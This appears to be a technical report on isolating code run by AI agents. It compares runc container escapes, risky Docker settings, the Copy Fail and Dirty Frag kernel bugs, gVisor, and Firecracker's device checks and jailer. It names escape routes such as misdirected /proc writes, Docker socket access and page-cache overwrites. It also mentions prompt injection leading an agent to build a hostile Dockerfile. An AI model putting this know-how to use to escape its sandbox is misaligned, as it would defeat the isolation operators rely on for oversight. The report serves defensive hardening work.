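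CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker redirect runc's own writes to files in /proc. Runc makes one such write to put a container under AppArmor or SELinux. If the attacker redirected it to another /proc file where it had no effect, the container started without its access rules. OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025) notes that redirected writes could also do direct damage. Runc writes the container's kernel settings in the same way, and an attacker who could choose the text of one could redirect that write to the crash setting, allowing a full escape. Redirecting even the name of Docker's default AppArmor profile to the emergency-command file would crash the host.

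The maintainers had known such an attack was possible. After a related bug in 2019, they made runc check that the destination was a file in /proc, but not that it was the right file. They had discussed the gap publicly at conferences and were working on a broader fix when researchers reported the vulnerability.

To exploit any of the three bugs, an attacker has to influence how a container starts. Sarai states that all the attacks need custom mounts and that a Dockerfile, the script from which Docker builds an image, can supply them. Python snippets can't influence the start if they run in a container that the application has already started with fixed settings. A coding agent can if it is allowed to start its own containers, or if it builds images from Dockerfiles it has written or found in a repository. If the agent builds images, a prompt injection might be enough to introduce a harmful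 Dockerfile.

Runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fix all three bugs. The fixes took more than 20 patches, partly because the maintainers reworked how runc opens files in general. They did not update the unsupported 1.1 series. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, Ubuntu left its own runc package unfixed because it considered the backport too intrusive, while the packages Docker distributes include the fixes. These attacks can therefore work on one machine and fail on another with the same Docker settings.

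Sarai's analysis found similar errors in crun and youki, two alternatives to runc, and some of them in LXC, an older container system. LXC's maintainers don't treat such escapes as security issues, because they regard any container without a user namespace as fundamentally insecure. Docker containers have no user namespace by default, so by LXC's standard they are not a boundary against a hostile root user. Runc's maintainers issue advisories for such escapes, but warn that it is very difficult, if not impossible, to run an untrusted program safely as root.

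The most recent runc vulnerability is much less serious. In *CVE-2026-41579*, Sarai (2026) rates its severity 3.3 out of 10 and describes how a malicious image could make runc delete a host file with one particular name or create a few links on the host with fixed names and targets. Docker's way of preparing images happens to prevent the attack, but Podman and containerd were exposed. Runc 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 fix the vulnerability.

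### Settings that remove the boundary

An attacker doesn't need a runc bug if the operator has already given the container access to the host. Three settings grant that access, and developers often choose them because an agent's tools won't work without them.

*Privileged mode* gives the container every capability and access to the host's devices, and it turns off the default seccomp and AppArmor rules. The container still has its own namespaces, but root inside it can mount the host's disk and change any file on it. People mostly use the mode to run Docker inside a container, which is also why some agent sandboxes use it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona, a sandbox product based on runc, starts every container in privileged mode. Operators can't restore the seccomp filter or the AppArmor profile without changing Daytona's source code.

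The *Docker socket* is the file through which programs send commands to Docker's background service. Developers mount it in a container so that an agent can build images or start a test database. The service normally runs as root and will start any container a client requests, including a privileged one with the whole host filesystem mounted. Code that can use the socket therefore has root's power over the host without exploiting any vulnerability. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, since a program can still connect to it and send commands. Access to the socket also lets code start containers with custom mounts, which the vulnerabilities of November 2025 require.

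*Writable host mounts* let the container change files that the host uses. If the mounted directory holds the host's scheduled jobs or system programs, the code can get the host to run something as root. A project directory is safer, but the code can still edit a build script or a Git hook (a script that Git runs automatically), which the developer may later run outside the container. This works even if the container's isolation is perfect. An application can lower the risk by giving the agent a copy of the project and having someone review the changes before they are copied back.

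Kubernetes, which runs containers across groups of machines, can reject such settings for everyone in a given part of a cluster. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends Kubernetes's "restricted" standard for agents and their sandboxes. The standard bars privileged mode, mounting host directories by path and using the host's namespaces. The ban on these mounts also keeps out the Docker socket, which reaches a container through a host mount.

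### A hardened container

The main change is to run the container in a *user namespace*, which maps its user numbers to different numbers on the host, so a program that is root inside the container has only the rights of an unprivileged user outside it. Dangerous files in /proc belong to the host's root, so the ordinary permission check stops the program from writing to them even if an attacker has tricked runc into exposing them. According to GitLab's advisory, runc's developers strongly recommend user namespaces for all containers and see little reason to avoid them since Linux 5.12, which made it much easier to share files between users with different numbers. Docker still leaves user namespaces off by default.

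*Rootless mode* goes further and runs Docker and runc themselves as an ordinary user. If an attacker misdirects a write by runc, the write has only that user's permissions. On a developer's laptop, the user may still own the SSH keys and cloud credentials that the attacker wants, so a separate account for the sandbox is safer.

If neither option is practical, the operator can run the program as a non-root user and set the no-new-privileges option, which prevents the program from becoming root through another program. The table shows how far each measure would have helped against the five serious vulnerabilities. Entries marked "likely" are inferences from how the attack works, and the others follow from the advisories.

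| Vulnerability | What the attacker needed | User namespace without host root | Rootless mode | Non-root user, no new privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | Malicious image, or exec into a container the attacker had altered | Stops it | Likely stops it | Stops it |
| CVE-2024-21626 | Malicious image, or exec into a container the attacker had altered | Likely limits it | Likely limits it | Likely limits it |
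| CVE-2025-31133 | Control over mounts at start, or a Dockerfile build | Stops the escape | Stops the escape | Stops the escape |
| CVE-2025-52565 | The same, with a console | Stops the escape | Stops the escape | Stops the escape |
| CVE-2025-52881 | Control over mounts at start, or a Dockerfile build | Not listed as a defence | Stops the escape | Not listed as a defence |

Rootless mode only partly protects against the 2024 leak, because the leak gave the container a path to the host's files. An unprivileged user could still have read any file that the host leaves readable to everyone, but could not have overwritten the host's system programs. Rootless mode works against CVE-2025-52881 where the other measures may not, because runc makes the harmful write, rather than the container's program.

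Docker's default AppArmor profile blocks the masking attack but not the console attack, and SELinux's default policy blocks the console attack but not the masking attack. CVE-2025-52881 lets an attacker start the container without either, so an operator who relied on these rules alone had no dependable protection until the update.

A read-only root filesystem would have made the exec attacks of 2019 and 2024 harder, since the attacker had to change files in the container first. It would not have stopped the malicious images, which already contain the attacker's changes. It also would not have fully protected an agent whose working directory was a writable project directory, because in the 2024 attack the attacker needed to replace only that path.

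A tighter seccomp profile probably wouldn't have stopped any of the five. None of the advisories lists one as a defence, and the attacks rely on ordinary file operations that almost every program needs, or on calls that runc makes itself. Withholding extra capabilities probably wouldn't have helped either, because the attacks work against containers with only the default set. Both measures mainly help against bugs in the shared kernel, where each blocked call prevents the container from reaching some kernel code.

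A tight profile is also hard to write for model-written code. The usual method is to record which calls a program makes and allow only those, but nobody knows in advance which program the model will write. For a tool that only runs Python on tables, the operator can record a large set of typical jobs and accept that an unusual one may fail. A general coding agent has to run compilers, package managers and test suites, so its profile may end up close to Docker's default.

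Podala Narasimha's example of a hardened Kubernetes sandbox runs as a non-root user with a read-only root filesystem, no capabilities, the runtime's default seccomp profile and fixed limits on memory and processor time. It also omits the access token that Kubernetes normally places in a container, which code could use to send commands to the cluster. Even with these restrictions, the sandbox runs under gVisor rather than runc alone. gVisor handles most of the container's system calls itself, which exposes less of the host kernel.

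## Copy Fail and Dirty Frag: kernel bugs that cross containers

Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, which became public in spring 2026, are bugs in the Linux kernel, so a program in a running container can reach them through its system calls. An attacker doesn't need to influence how the container starts, as the runc bugs of November 2025 required. The public exploit for Copy Fail is a short Python script that needs only the standard library, which is the kind of code a data-analysis sandbox is built to run.

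### One cached copy for the whole host

Memory is much faster than a disk, so the kernel keeps recently used parts of files in memory, in the *page cache*. The cache consists of pages, which are blocks of memory usually 4 kilobytes in size. When a program reads a file, the kernel supplies the data from the cache if it can. The kernel also runs programs from the cache. When a program writes to a file, the kernel checks the program's permission, changes the cached page and marks it for copying to disk.

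The kernel keeps one cached copy of a file for all the processes that use it. Namespaces give each container its own directory tree, but paths to the same underlying file still lead to the same cached pages. Containers often share many files because Docker images consist of layers, and with Docker's usual storage method, containers whose images share a base layer all read it from one copy on the host's disk. If a container modifies a file from that layer normally, the kernel first makes a private copy, and the other containers keep the original. A bug that lets a program write directly to the cached page bypasses both the permission check and the private copy.

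### Copy Fail and its discovery

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a bug in algif_aead, a module of the kernel's cryptographic interface. Programs use this interface by opening an AF_ALG socket, which normally requires no privileges. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), the disclosure by the security company Theori, describes how a program could overwrite four bytes at a time in the cached copy of any file it could read. Unlike many kernel exploits, the attack doesn't depend on timing.

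The flaw came from three changes to the kernel, each reasonable by itself. In 2011, developers added an algorithm for IPsec, a standard for encrypting network traffic. The algorithm used its output memory as scratch space. In 2015, a change let the cryptographic interface take cached file pages as input without copying them. Both changes were harmless while input and output used separate memory. In 2017, an optimisation made the interface use some of the same memory for both, so the algorithm could write scratch bytes into a cached file. The fix removes the optimisation.

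An attacker can use the flaw to alter the in-memory copy of a setuid program, which runs with its owner's rights, often root's, no matter who starts it. The kernel never marks the altered page as changed, so the file on disk stays the same, and integrity checks that compare on-disk files don't detect the change.

An attacker inside a container can become root in that container, and other containers that use the same file also get the altered version. To take over the host, the attacker also needs a process with host privileges to run or trust a file that the container can read. A privileged container built on the same base layer would probably be enough. Xint's *Copy Fail*, Theori's public page on the flaw, puts container clusters and agent sandboxes in its highest category for urgent patching.

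Theori describes the discovery of Copy Fail as AI-assisted. It started with Taeyang Lee, a Theori researcher who had studied the kernel's cryptographic interface in earlier work and suspected that cached file pages could cause trouble there. Theori then ran its AI tool, Xint Code, on the kernel's cryptographic code, with a prompt that included Lee's observation that such pages could arrive as input. The scan took about an hour, and Copy Fail was its most serious finding.

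InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* describes the discovery as an hour's scan with a single prompt, but doesn't mention how much of the answer the prompt contained. Theori also sells the scanning tool. Even so, the flaw had gone unnoticed for almost nine years, and Theori reports that the same scan found other serious bugs, including another way to become root.

If such tools make kernel bugs easier to find, operators of shared kernels will have to patch in a hurry more often. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) has nine entries for the period from Copy Fail's disclosure to early July, all with public exploit code.

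### Dirty Frag and its broken embargo

The researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag on 7 May 2026. It combines two flaws in the kernel's network code, both of the same general kind as Copy Fail. Tok (2026) explains in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability* that the kernel decrypts incoming data in place, and that the memory it writes to can be a cached page of a file that the attacker has permission to read but not to change.

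CVE-2026-43284 is in ESP, the part of IPsec that encrypts packets, and dates from January 2017. To exploit it, a program needs administrative rights over a network namespace. An ordinary user can get these by creating a user namespace, if the distribution allows it, and Ubuntu sometimes doesn't. CVE-2026-43500 is in RxRPC, a network protocol used mainly by the AFS file system, and dates from June 2023. It doesn't require a new namespace, but most distributions don't include the RxRPC module. Ubuntu loads it by default, so the two flaws together gave Kim root on every major distribution he tested.

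Researchers usually keep a vulnerability secret, or under embargo, until an agreed date so that distributions can prepare patches. Kim's embargo was due to end on 12 May, but an exploit appeared five days early, and the maintainers of the distributions' security list asked him to publish. SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, claims to have written one of the early exploits without leaked information. By SiCk's account, another researcher had publicly remarked that a new fix in the kernel's network code looked like Copy Fail, and SiCk worked backwards from that fix. If this is right, an embargo offers little protection once the fix is public.

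The early publication also meant that Dirty Frag had no CVE number at first. Tok points out that automated systems that track vulnerabilities by number would have missed it. A third flaw, Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), followed within about a week and was also in the ESP code.

### How long hosts stayed exposed

Theori reported Copy Fail to the kernel's security team on 23 March, and the fix entered the main Linux source code on 1 April. Public disclosure followed on 29 April, when many distributions still had no fixed kernel. Such a fix protects a host only after the distribution has built a new kernel and the operator has installed it, which normally means restarting the machine and every container on it.

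Google Cloud's security bulletins for its Kubernetes service (*GKE*, 2026) covered Copy Fail on 30 April and added fixed versions on 4 May. Amazon's standard Linux machine images received the patch on 5 May, according to Aspect's *CVE-2026-31431, CVE-2026-43284*. On 27 May, Docker (2026) still said Ubuntu had no kernel fix. Wiz's *CVE-2026-31431* lists an Ubuntu update but gives no date for it.

Attacks began before most of these patches came out. On 30 April, University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) cited reports of attacks and a count of 91 public exploits. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added Copy Fail to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May, according to Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026). The catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used, but not necessarily to escape a container.

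AlmaLinux had test kernels for Dirty Frag on the day the bug was disclosed and production updates a day later. Google was slower, and its bulletin still listed no fixed version when the company revised it on 20 May.

The evidence that attackers have exploited Dirty Frag is also less clear. Microsoft's *Active attack Dirty Frag Linux vulnerability expands post-compromise risk* (2026) describes an active campaign, but the Wisconsin tracker lists no active exploitation. Noxen's *Dirty Frag* (2026) notes that CISA had not added the vulnerability to the catalogue by 20 May. Attackers typically use such flaws after breaking in another way, so their use is easy to miss.

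### What Docker's default profile allowed

When Theori disclosed Copy Fail, Docker's default seccomp filter and default AppArmor rules both allowed AF_ALG sockets. Docker acknowledges that an attacker in a default container needed nothing else, not even an extra capability.

Docker blocked the socket type in version 29.4.2. An older Linux system call, socketcall, can also create sockets, but it passes the type in the program's memory, where a seccomp filter can't read it. Docker therefore blocked socketcall altogether, and many 32-bit programs in containers lost their network connections.

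Docker 29.4.3 allowed socketcall again and added AppArmor and SELinux rules, which the kernel applies when it creates a socket, whichever call the program used. On a host with neither AppArmor nor SELinux, a program can still use socketcall to create the sockets these rules block. Even 64-bit programs can do this on ordinary PC processors. The SELinux rule also depends on a Docker option that is off by default, according to NewReleases' *moby/moby docker-v29.4.3*. Docker's documentation still lists socketcall as blocked, so operators should check the profile in use.

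Docker once had a filter that would have blocked AF_ALG. It came from a change by the Docker engineer Justin Cormack, who limited containers to five socket families, covering local, internet, kernel-messaging and raw network traffic, arguing that the others were less likely to have had a proper security audit. Docker's developers later reversed the change in *Merge pull request #33108*. According to Docker's *Release notes* (2026), version 29.10.0, released on 16 November 2026, again blocks obsolete socket families by default.

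The default filter gave more protection against Dirty Frag's ESP flaw, because it stops programs from creating the namespace needed to exploit it. Google lists containers with this kind of filter as unaffected unless the operator has granted them network administration rights. However, Kubernetes normally applies no seccomp filter unless the operator requests one. Sysdig warns that any container able to open the relevant sockets exposes the host. For the ESP flaw, this warning is too broad for containers with the default filter, but it does apply to containers without one.

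It is harder to tell whether Docker's seccomp filter protected containers from the RxRPC flaw. The filter allowed the socket type, and Google lists Ubuntu machines as vulnerable without mentioning any protection from seccomp. But RxRPC normally takes its encryption keys from the kernel's keyring, and Docker's filter blocks the calls for adding keys, which may have stopped the attack. The table shows how the three flaws affect containers with different settings. "Likely" means the entry is inferred from how the flaw works.

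| Container on an unpatched host | Copy Fail | Dirty Frag, ESP | Dirty Frag, RxRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seccomp filter | Exposed | Exposed if the host lets users create namespaces | Likely exposed if the module is available |
| Docker's defaults at disclosure | Exposed | Protected | Unclear if the module is available |
| Docker 29.4.3 defaults with AppArmor | Protected | Protected | Unclear if the module is available |
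| Default filter, but only local and internet sockets, and no socketcall | Likely protected | Protected | Likely protected |

The default container of April 2026 therefore did not stop Copy Fail, and neither did many containers that operators would have called hardened. Running as a non-root user with no-new-privileges stops a program from gaining root through an altered setuid file in its own container, but the program can still alter the cached file for others. Removing capabilities doesn't help, because the attack needs none.

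User namespaces and rootless mode limit the damage. *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), a lab report on the rootless Podman containers that the GNOME project uses to test code, describes how the kernel rejected the exploit's attempt to gain privileges. But the exploit needs no privileges to write to the page cache, so a rootless container could presumably still corrupt files it shares with other workloads.

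A filter that allowed only local and internet sockets would have stopped Copy Fail from the start, with little effect on a sandbox that runs Python on tables. Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* reports that SELinux stopped the Fragnesia exploit on the company's OpenShift platform by blocking a step in setting up the namespace, even in a privileged container running as root without a seccomp filter. A well-chosen configuration could therefore withstand these particular bugs, but the operator had to choose it before anyone knew which part of the kernel was at fault.

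### The same bug inside a microVM

E2B, which sells sandboxes based on Firecracker, announced a day after the disclosure that Copy Fail did not affect them. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, says this is because each sandbox has its own kernel, memory and page cache, and because E2B builds its guest kernels without the vulnerable module.

The company has a commercial interest, but the mechanism supports its claim about the page cache. A guest's page cache is in the guest's memory. If the guest kernel had the bug, a program could alter the guest's cached files and become root in the guest. It couldn't alter files cached by the host or another guest, because the processor keeps the guest out of their memory.

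The host also keeps its own cache, which could contain a disk image that several guests use. A guest can change that image only by sending write requests to its virtual disk, and Firecracker rejects them if the disk is read-only. Copy Fail wouldn't produce a write request, because the guest kernel never marks the altered page for copying to disk.

The argument would fail if the host mapped one of its files directly into guest memory and let the guest write to it. Some virtual machines map files directly to avoid keeping two copies, so their operators have to make the mapping read-only or private. Sandbox services also often start guests from a saved memory image. Firecracker maps that image privately, so a guest gets its own copy of a page when it first writes to that page.

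Srnka's other reason has little to do with microVMs, because anyone who builds a kernel can leave out unused modules. Google's Container-Optimized OS, for example, has no RxRPC module, so it avoided the half of Dirty Frag that depends on it. Leaving out a module also protects only against bugs in that module, whereas the separate page cache also confines Dirty Frag.

The host under the microVMs may have the same kernel bug, so it still needs the patch. Srnka notes that a program would first have to escape from Firecracker to exploit the bug there. The microVM boundary also doesn't protect users from each other if an application runs their snippets in the same microVM, because the snippets share the guest's page cache just as containers share the host's.

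### gVisor, a kernel in an ordinary process

InfoQ reports that Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd recommended microVMs and gVisor as alternatives to plain containers after Copy Fail. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host without creating a full virtual machine. That kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary host process written in the memory-safe language Go.

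When a program in the sandbox makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and passes it to the Sentry. The Sentry carries out most calls itself, using its own network code and its own records of processes and open files. If a program requests a socket type that the Sentry doesn't support, the Sentry returns an error and the host kernel never receives the request. The Sentry still uses the host kernel for some work, such as getting memory and reading file data, but a strict seccomp filter limits which calls the Sentry can make.

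To attack the host kernel, a program would generally have to take over the Sentry and then exploit a kernel bug reachable through one of the few system calls the filter permits. That barrier is stronger than a runc container's, but the host kernel is still shared and the Sentry can have its own bugs. gVisor can also run without the processor's virtualization features, so it works on rented cloud machines without nested virtualization, where Firecracker can't run.

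The main drawbacks are lower speed and incomplete compatibility. Interception slows each system call, while ordinary computation runs directly on the processor at nearly full speed. A long calculation on a table may hardly slow down, but installing packages or running a test suite can take noticeably longer because it can involve thousands of small file operations. The Sentry also lacks some of Linux's less common system calls and options, so certain debuggers, container tools and programs that load code into the kernel may not work. This affects a general coding agent more than a tool that only runs Python.

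Google lists GKE Sandbox, its gVisor product, as unaffected by Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, and Google Cloud reported the same for an earlier kernel flaw, CVE-2020-14386. Google has a commercial interest in this claim, but it fits gVisor's design, because sandboxed programs can't reach the host's ESP or RxRPC code. Copy Fail should also be blocked, because gVisor's Sentry doesn't support the cryptographic socket type it uses.

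gVisor can protect the host only once it is running. In June 2026, Google described several vulnerabilities in containerd, the program that manages containers on its Kubernetes machines. One could let a malicious image run a command on the host. Containerd processed the harmful settings on the host before it started gVisor, so the sandbox gave no protection. The attacker needed permission to create pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers, and an agent that can only run code in an existing sandbox doesn't have it.

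## Firecracker: the virtio devices, the monitor process and the jailer

Amazon built Firecracker to replace an earlier design of AWS Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs, called functions, on demand. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* that Lambda originally ran each function in a Linux container and gave each customer separate virtual machines to hold the containers. Amazon moved away from this design because restricting system calls tightly enough to protect a shared kernel would have broken some customers' programs, and because fixed-size virtual machines were hard to fill without wasting memory. It wanted to give every function its own virtual machine, which meant making the machines very small.

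A server with 1 TB of memory can hold about 8,000 functions of 128 MB each. In the paper's tests, QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, used about 131 MB per virtual machine on top of the guest's own memory. For 8,000 machines, that overhead would take up the whole terabyte. Firecracker used about 3 MB per machine, or about 24 GB for all 8,000.

The paper also reports that Firecracker reached application code in under 125 milliseconds and could create up to 150 microVMs a second on one host. The Firecracker project's home page still gives both figures, along with a memory overhead of less than 5 MiB. The start-up time depends on a guest kernel without unneeded drivers. In the same test, the standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel took 900 milliseconds longer.

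Even a 125-millisecond boot was too slow for Lambda when a customer was waiting, so each server keeps a few microVMs already booted. Lambda also reuses a microVM for later calls to the same function, but never for a different function. An agent service could similarly give each user or session its own microVM.

Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust in 2020, while QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code. Both also rely on KVM, which the paper put at 120,000 lines of host kernel code, so the ratio between them is smaller when that code is counted too. Firecracker's developers started from crosvm, the monitor Google wrote for Chrome OS, and mostly removed code. The 2020 version had no BIOS and no PCI bus (the usual way to connect devices in a PC), couldn't boot Windows and couldn't move a running guest to another host.

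### Five devices, compared with QEMU's forty

The project's home page lists five emulated devices. Two are the virtio disk and network card. A third, virtio-vsock, lets programs in the guest exchange data with programs on the host without using the network. The fourth is a serial console for text input and output, and the fifth is a keyboard controller that does little more than let the guest request a restart. In 2020, the keyboard controller's code was under 50 lines long, the serial console's about 250 and the virtio disk's around 1,400.

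Later releases added optional devices, including one that returns unused guest memory to the host and one that supplies random numbers. The guest can reach an optional device only if the operator has configured it, so the operator can minimize the attack surface by leaving out devices the workload doesn't need. An assistant that only analyses tables, for example, may not need the network card.

QEMU has to support old operating systems and many kinds of machine, and in 2020 it emulated more than 40 devices, including USB, video and audio hardware. An operator can leave most of these devices out of a virtual machine, so the full count overstates what one guest can reach, but it is easy to leave in unused ones. In 2015, the security company CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a buffer overflow in QEMU's emulated floppy-disk controller that could let a guest take over the QEMU process. Many virtual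 machines had the controller by default, and it could remain reachable even after an administrator disabled the floppy drive. QEMU has since added a minimal machine type, modelled on Firecracker, that omits most old hardware.

Firecracker's developers also chose to give guests a virtual disk instead of direct access to a host directory. With a shared directory, an agent's changes appear on the host at once, but the guest can send file names and other filesystem requests for the host to process. With a virtual disk, the host only reads and writes numbered blocks, but the operator has to copy files into and out of the disk image. The safest place to examine an agent's changes is inside another guest, because mounting the image on the host would expose the host's filesystem code to data the agent wrote.

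A small device set also limits disk and network speed. In the paper's tests, a Firecracker guest completed about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, because Firecracker handled requests one at a time. Network traffic reached about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 on the host. Neither limit would matter much for a script that analyses a table, but the slower disk might noticeably delay an agent that installs packages or runs a large test suite.

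### One disk read, step by step

Suppose a program in the guest reads sales.csv, so the guest kernel must fetch 4,096 bytes starting at sector 2,048 of the virtual disk. A sector is 512 bytes, so the data starts at byte 1,048,576 of the disk image on the host.

When the guest starts, its disk driver sets up a queue with three parts in guest memory. Each entry in the *descriptor table* gives a buffer's address and length, whether the device may write to it, and the number of the next entry if the request continues. The *available ring* lists requests that are ready for the device, and the *used ring* lists those the device has finished. The driver writes the size and location of these parts to the device's registers and then activates the device.

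To request the data, the driver fills in three linked descriptors. The first points to a short header containing the operation (a read) and the sector number, the second to a 4,096-byte buffer for the data, and the third to a single byte for the result. The driver adds the number of the first descriptor to the available ring, increases the ring's counter and writes to the device's notification register. The write causes a VM exit, and KVM wakes a thread in the Firecracker process.

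The thread compares the ring's counter with its own to see how many requests are waiting. It then follows the chain of descriptors, reads the header and converts the guest's addresses into addresses in Firecracker's memory, where the host has mapped all of the guest's memory. It has the host kernel read 4,096 bytes from the disk image into the guest's buffer. After the read, the thread writes the result byte, adds the request to the used ring and has KVM send the guest an interrupt. The guest kernel can then pass the data to the program.

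The guest supplies every value in this exchange except the contents of the disk image and the final result, so the monitor has to check each one in case the guest kernel is hostile.

| Value the guest controls | What the monitor must check | Possible result if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Size and location of the queue | The size is allowed, the whole queue is in guest memory, and neither changes after activation | The monitor reads or writes outside guest memory |
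| Counter in the available ring | No more requests are waiting than the queue can hold | The monitor processes old entries again or gets stuck |
| Descriptor numbers | Each is within the table, and the chain ends | The monitor reads beyond the table or loops forever |
| Address and length of each buffer | The whole buffer is in guest memory | The monitor overwrites or reveals its own memory |
| Flag that lets the device write | The data and result buffers have it | The device overwrites guest data that should be read-only |
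| Sector number and amount of data | The whole range is on the disk | A write extends the disk image and fills the host's storage |

The buffer check is the most important, and it is easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose the guest supplies a 4,096-byte buffer that starts 2,048 bytes before the end of its memory. The start address is valid, but half of the buffer lies outside guest memory. If the monitor checked only the start address, it would copy 2,048 bytes from the disk image into whatever came next in its own address space. The guest can choose those bytes by writing them to its disk first. The monitor also has to add the address and length safely, since a very large length can make the sum wrap around to a small number that looks valid.

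Even a correct check can fail if the guest changes a value after the monitor checks it but before the monitor uses it. A guest with two virtual processors can use one to submit a request and the other to change the descriptor while the monitor is reading it. The monitor therefore has to copy each value once, check the copy and use only the copy afterwards.

Rust prevents many memory errors at compile time or stops the program when one occurs, but it can't fully protect code that accesses the guest's memory. The guest can change that memory at any time, which breaks the assumptions behind Rust's guarantees, so the monitor has to access it through code the compiler can't fully check. Firecracker shares much of that code with other monitors through the open-source rust-vmm project, so a bug or a fix there can affect all of them.

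The guest can also send too many valid requests. Firecracker lets an operator limit the rate and volume of disk and network traffic for each device. Agache and colleagues explain that these limits cap the processor time a guest can use in the monitor and the host kernel.

Packets use the same kind of queue, but passing Firecracker's checks doesn't make a packet's contents safe for the host's network code.

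### What the jailer leaves to an attacker

An attacker who exploits an error in these checks usually gains control of the Firecracker process and access to whatever it has open, such as the guest's disk images, its TAP device and its connection to KVM. The attacker already had indirect access to most of this, but can now also make system calls directly to the host kernel. The attacker is then in much the same position as a program in a container, and what they can do next depends on how tightly the operator has restricted the process.

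Firecracker's companion program, the *jailer*, sets up the restrictions. It starts as root and creates a directory containing the Firecracker program, the few device files it needs and the microVM's own files, such as its disk image. It then makes this the root directory for the process (chroot), applies the operator's resource limits, switches to an unprivileged user and replaces itself with Firecracker. antiTree (2026) points out in *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* that this leaves no privileged jailer process running beside the guest for an attacker to target.

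The jailer puts Firecracker in separate process and network namespaces only if the operator asks for them. The operator also chooses the user ID that Firecracker runs under, and should choose a different one for each microVM. If two monitor processes run as the same user, an attacker who controls one may be able to interfere with the other or with its files.

Firecracker installs seccomp filters on itself just before the guest starts. It has separate filters for the thread that receives the operator's commands, the thread that emulates devices and the threads that run the guest's virtual processors. In 2020, the filter allowed 24 system calls and checked their arguments. Andronchik and Lokhmakov later counted 55 allowed calls in E2B's version. The argument checks can be as valuable as a short list of allowed calls. For instance, Firecracker's filter allows only local sockets, which should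 stop an attacker from creating the cryptographic sockets used in Copy Fail.

The separation between threads is weaker than it looks because they share one address space. An attacker who fully controls one thread can change the memory a second thread uses, and may be able to make the second thread issue system calls that the first thread's filter forbids.

antiTree identifies a larger gap. The default filter allows io_uring, the fast interface for reading and writing that Docker blocks in its containers. A program using io_uring places its requests in memory shared with the kernel, where seccomp can't inspect them. An attacker who controls the monitor could therefore use io_uring for some file operations that the filter would reject as ordinary system calls. Firecracker needs io_uring only for an optional disk mode that processes several requests at once, and the project has labelled that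 mode a developer preview for four years. Firecracker does try to restrict its own use of the interface, but antiTree doubts that this would stop an attacker who already controls the process.

Operators who don't use the optional disk mode can supply a stricter filter, and recent Linux kernels have a setting that turns io_uring off. The gap doesn't give the attacker root. The kernel still checks file permissions for requests made through io_uring, and the chroot directory still limits which files the process can name.

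An attacker in a properly jailed process therefore normally needs a second bug, most likely in the host kernel or in KVM, to reach the rest of the host. Without the jailer, the first bug may be enough. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes a 2026 demonstration in which the researcher ran Firecracker as root without the jailer, so code running in the monitor process already had root's power over the host. Operators are not supposed to run Firecracker this way in production.

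### Firecracker's published vulnerabilities

Firecracker's advisories include one for the jailer and several for its emulated devices. In the table, "monitor" means the Firecracker process.

| Vulnerability | Component | What it required | Effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-18960 | vsock | A guest with a vsock device | Buffer overflow that crashes the monitor and may be exploitable | 0.18.1, 0.19.1 |
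| CVE-2020-16843 | Network card | Heavy incoming traffic | The guest's network connection freezes | 0.20.1, 0.21.2 |
| CVE-2020-27174 | Serial console | Data sent to the console's input | The monitor's memory use grows without limit | 0.21.3, 0.22.1 |
| CVE-2026-1386 | Jailer | A host user with access to the jailer's directory | The user can overwrite files on the host | 1.13.2, 1.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-5747 | virtio over PCI | Root in the guest and the PCI option turned on | The monitor crashes, or possibly runs the attacker's code | 1.14.4, 1.15.1 |

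The two bugs from 2020 affect availability. Neither lets the guest run code outside the boundary, although a monitor that uses too much memory can affect other workloads on the host. The 2019 bug was more serious, but it affected only versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0, and only microVMs with a vsock device.

In CVE-2026-1386, as in the runc bugs, a program with root privileges can be made to follow a symbolic link to the wrong file. But AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes an attack by a user on the host. The jailer does its work before the guest starts, so a program in the guest can't ordinarily create the link, whereas runc has to process a container's files and mounts with the host's privileges. For operators who couldn't update, AWS recommended giving only trusted users access to the jailer's directory.

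After a first escape, an attacker who controls a jailed monitor may be able to leave a link for the next microVM that uses the same directory. Creating a new directory for each microVM would remove this risk. antiTree describes a similar error in the jailer, fixed in 2026, that affected only ARM hosts. The jailer wrote a file and changed its owner without checking that the path still led to the intended file.

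CVE-2026-5747 is the most relevant to agent sandboxes because an attacker inside the guest can trigger it. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a guest could change the queue settings (first row of the earlier table) after activating the device, and the monitor might then write outside the intended memory. NIST, which runs the US vulnerability database, also lists division by zero among the errors, and in Rust that would stop the monitor. A crash ends only that guest's session, because each microVM has its own monitor process. OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10.

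The attacker must be root in the guest, but this requirement gives agent sandboxes little protection, since many give the agent root so that it can install packages. To run code on the host, the attacker also needs something else, such as a custom guest kernel or certain settings for snapshots, the saved images from which sandbox services often start guests. The operator normally chooses the guest kernel, but root in the guest may be able to load kernel modules, and it is unclear how close that comes to having a custom kernel. Any code run on the host this way would run in the monitor process, so the jailer's restrictions would still apply.

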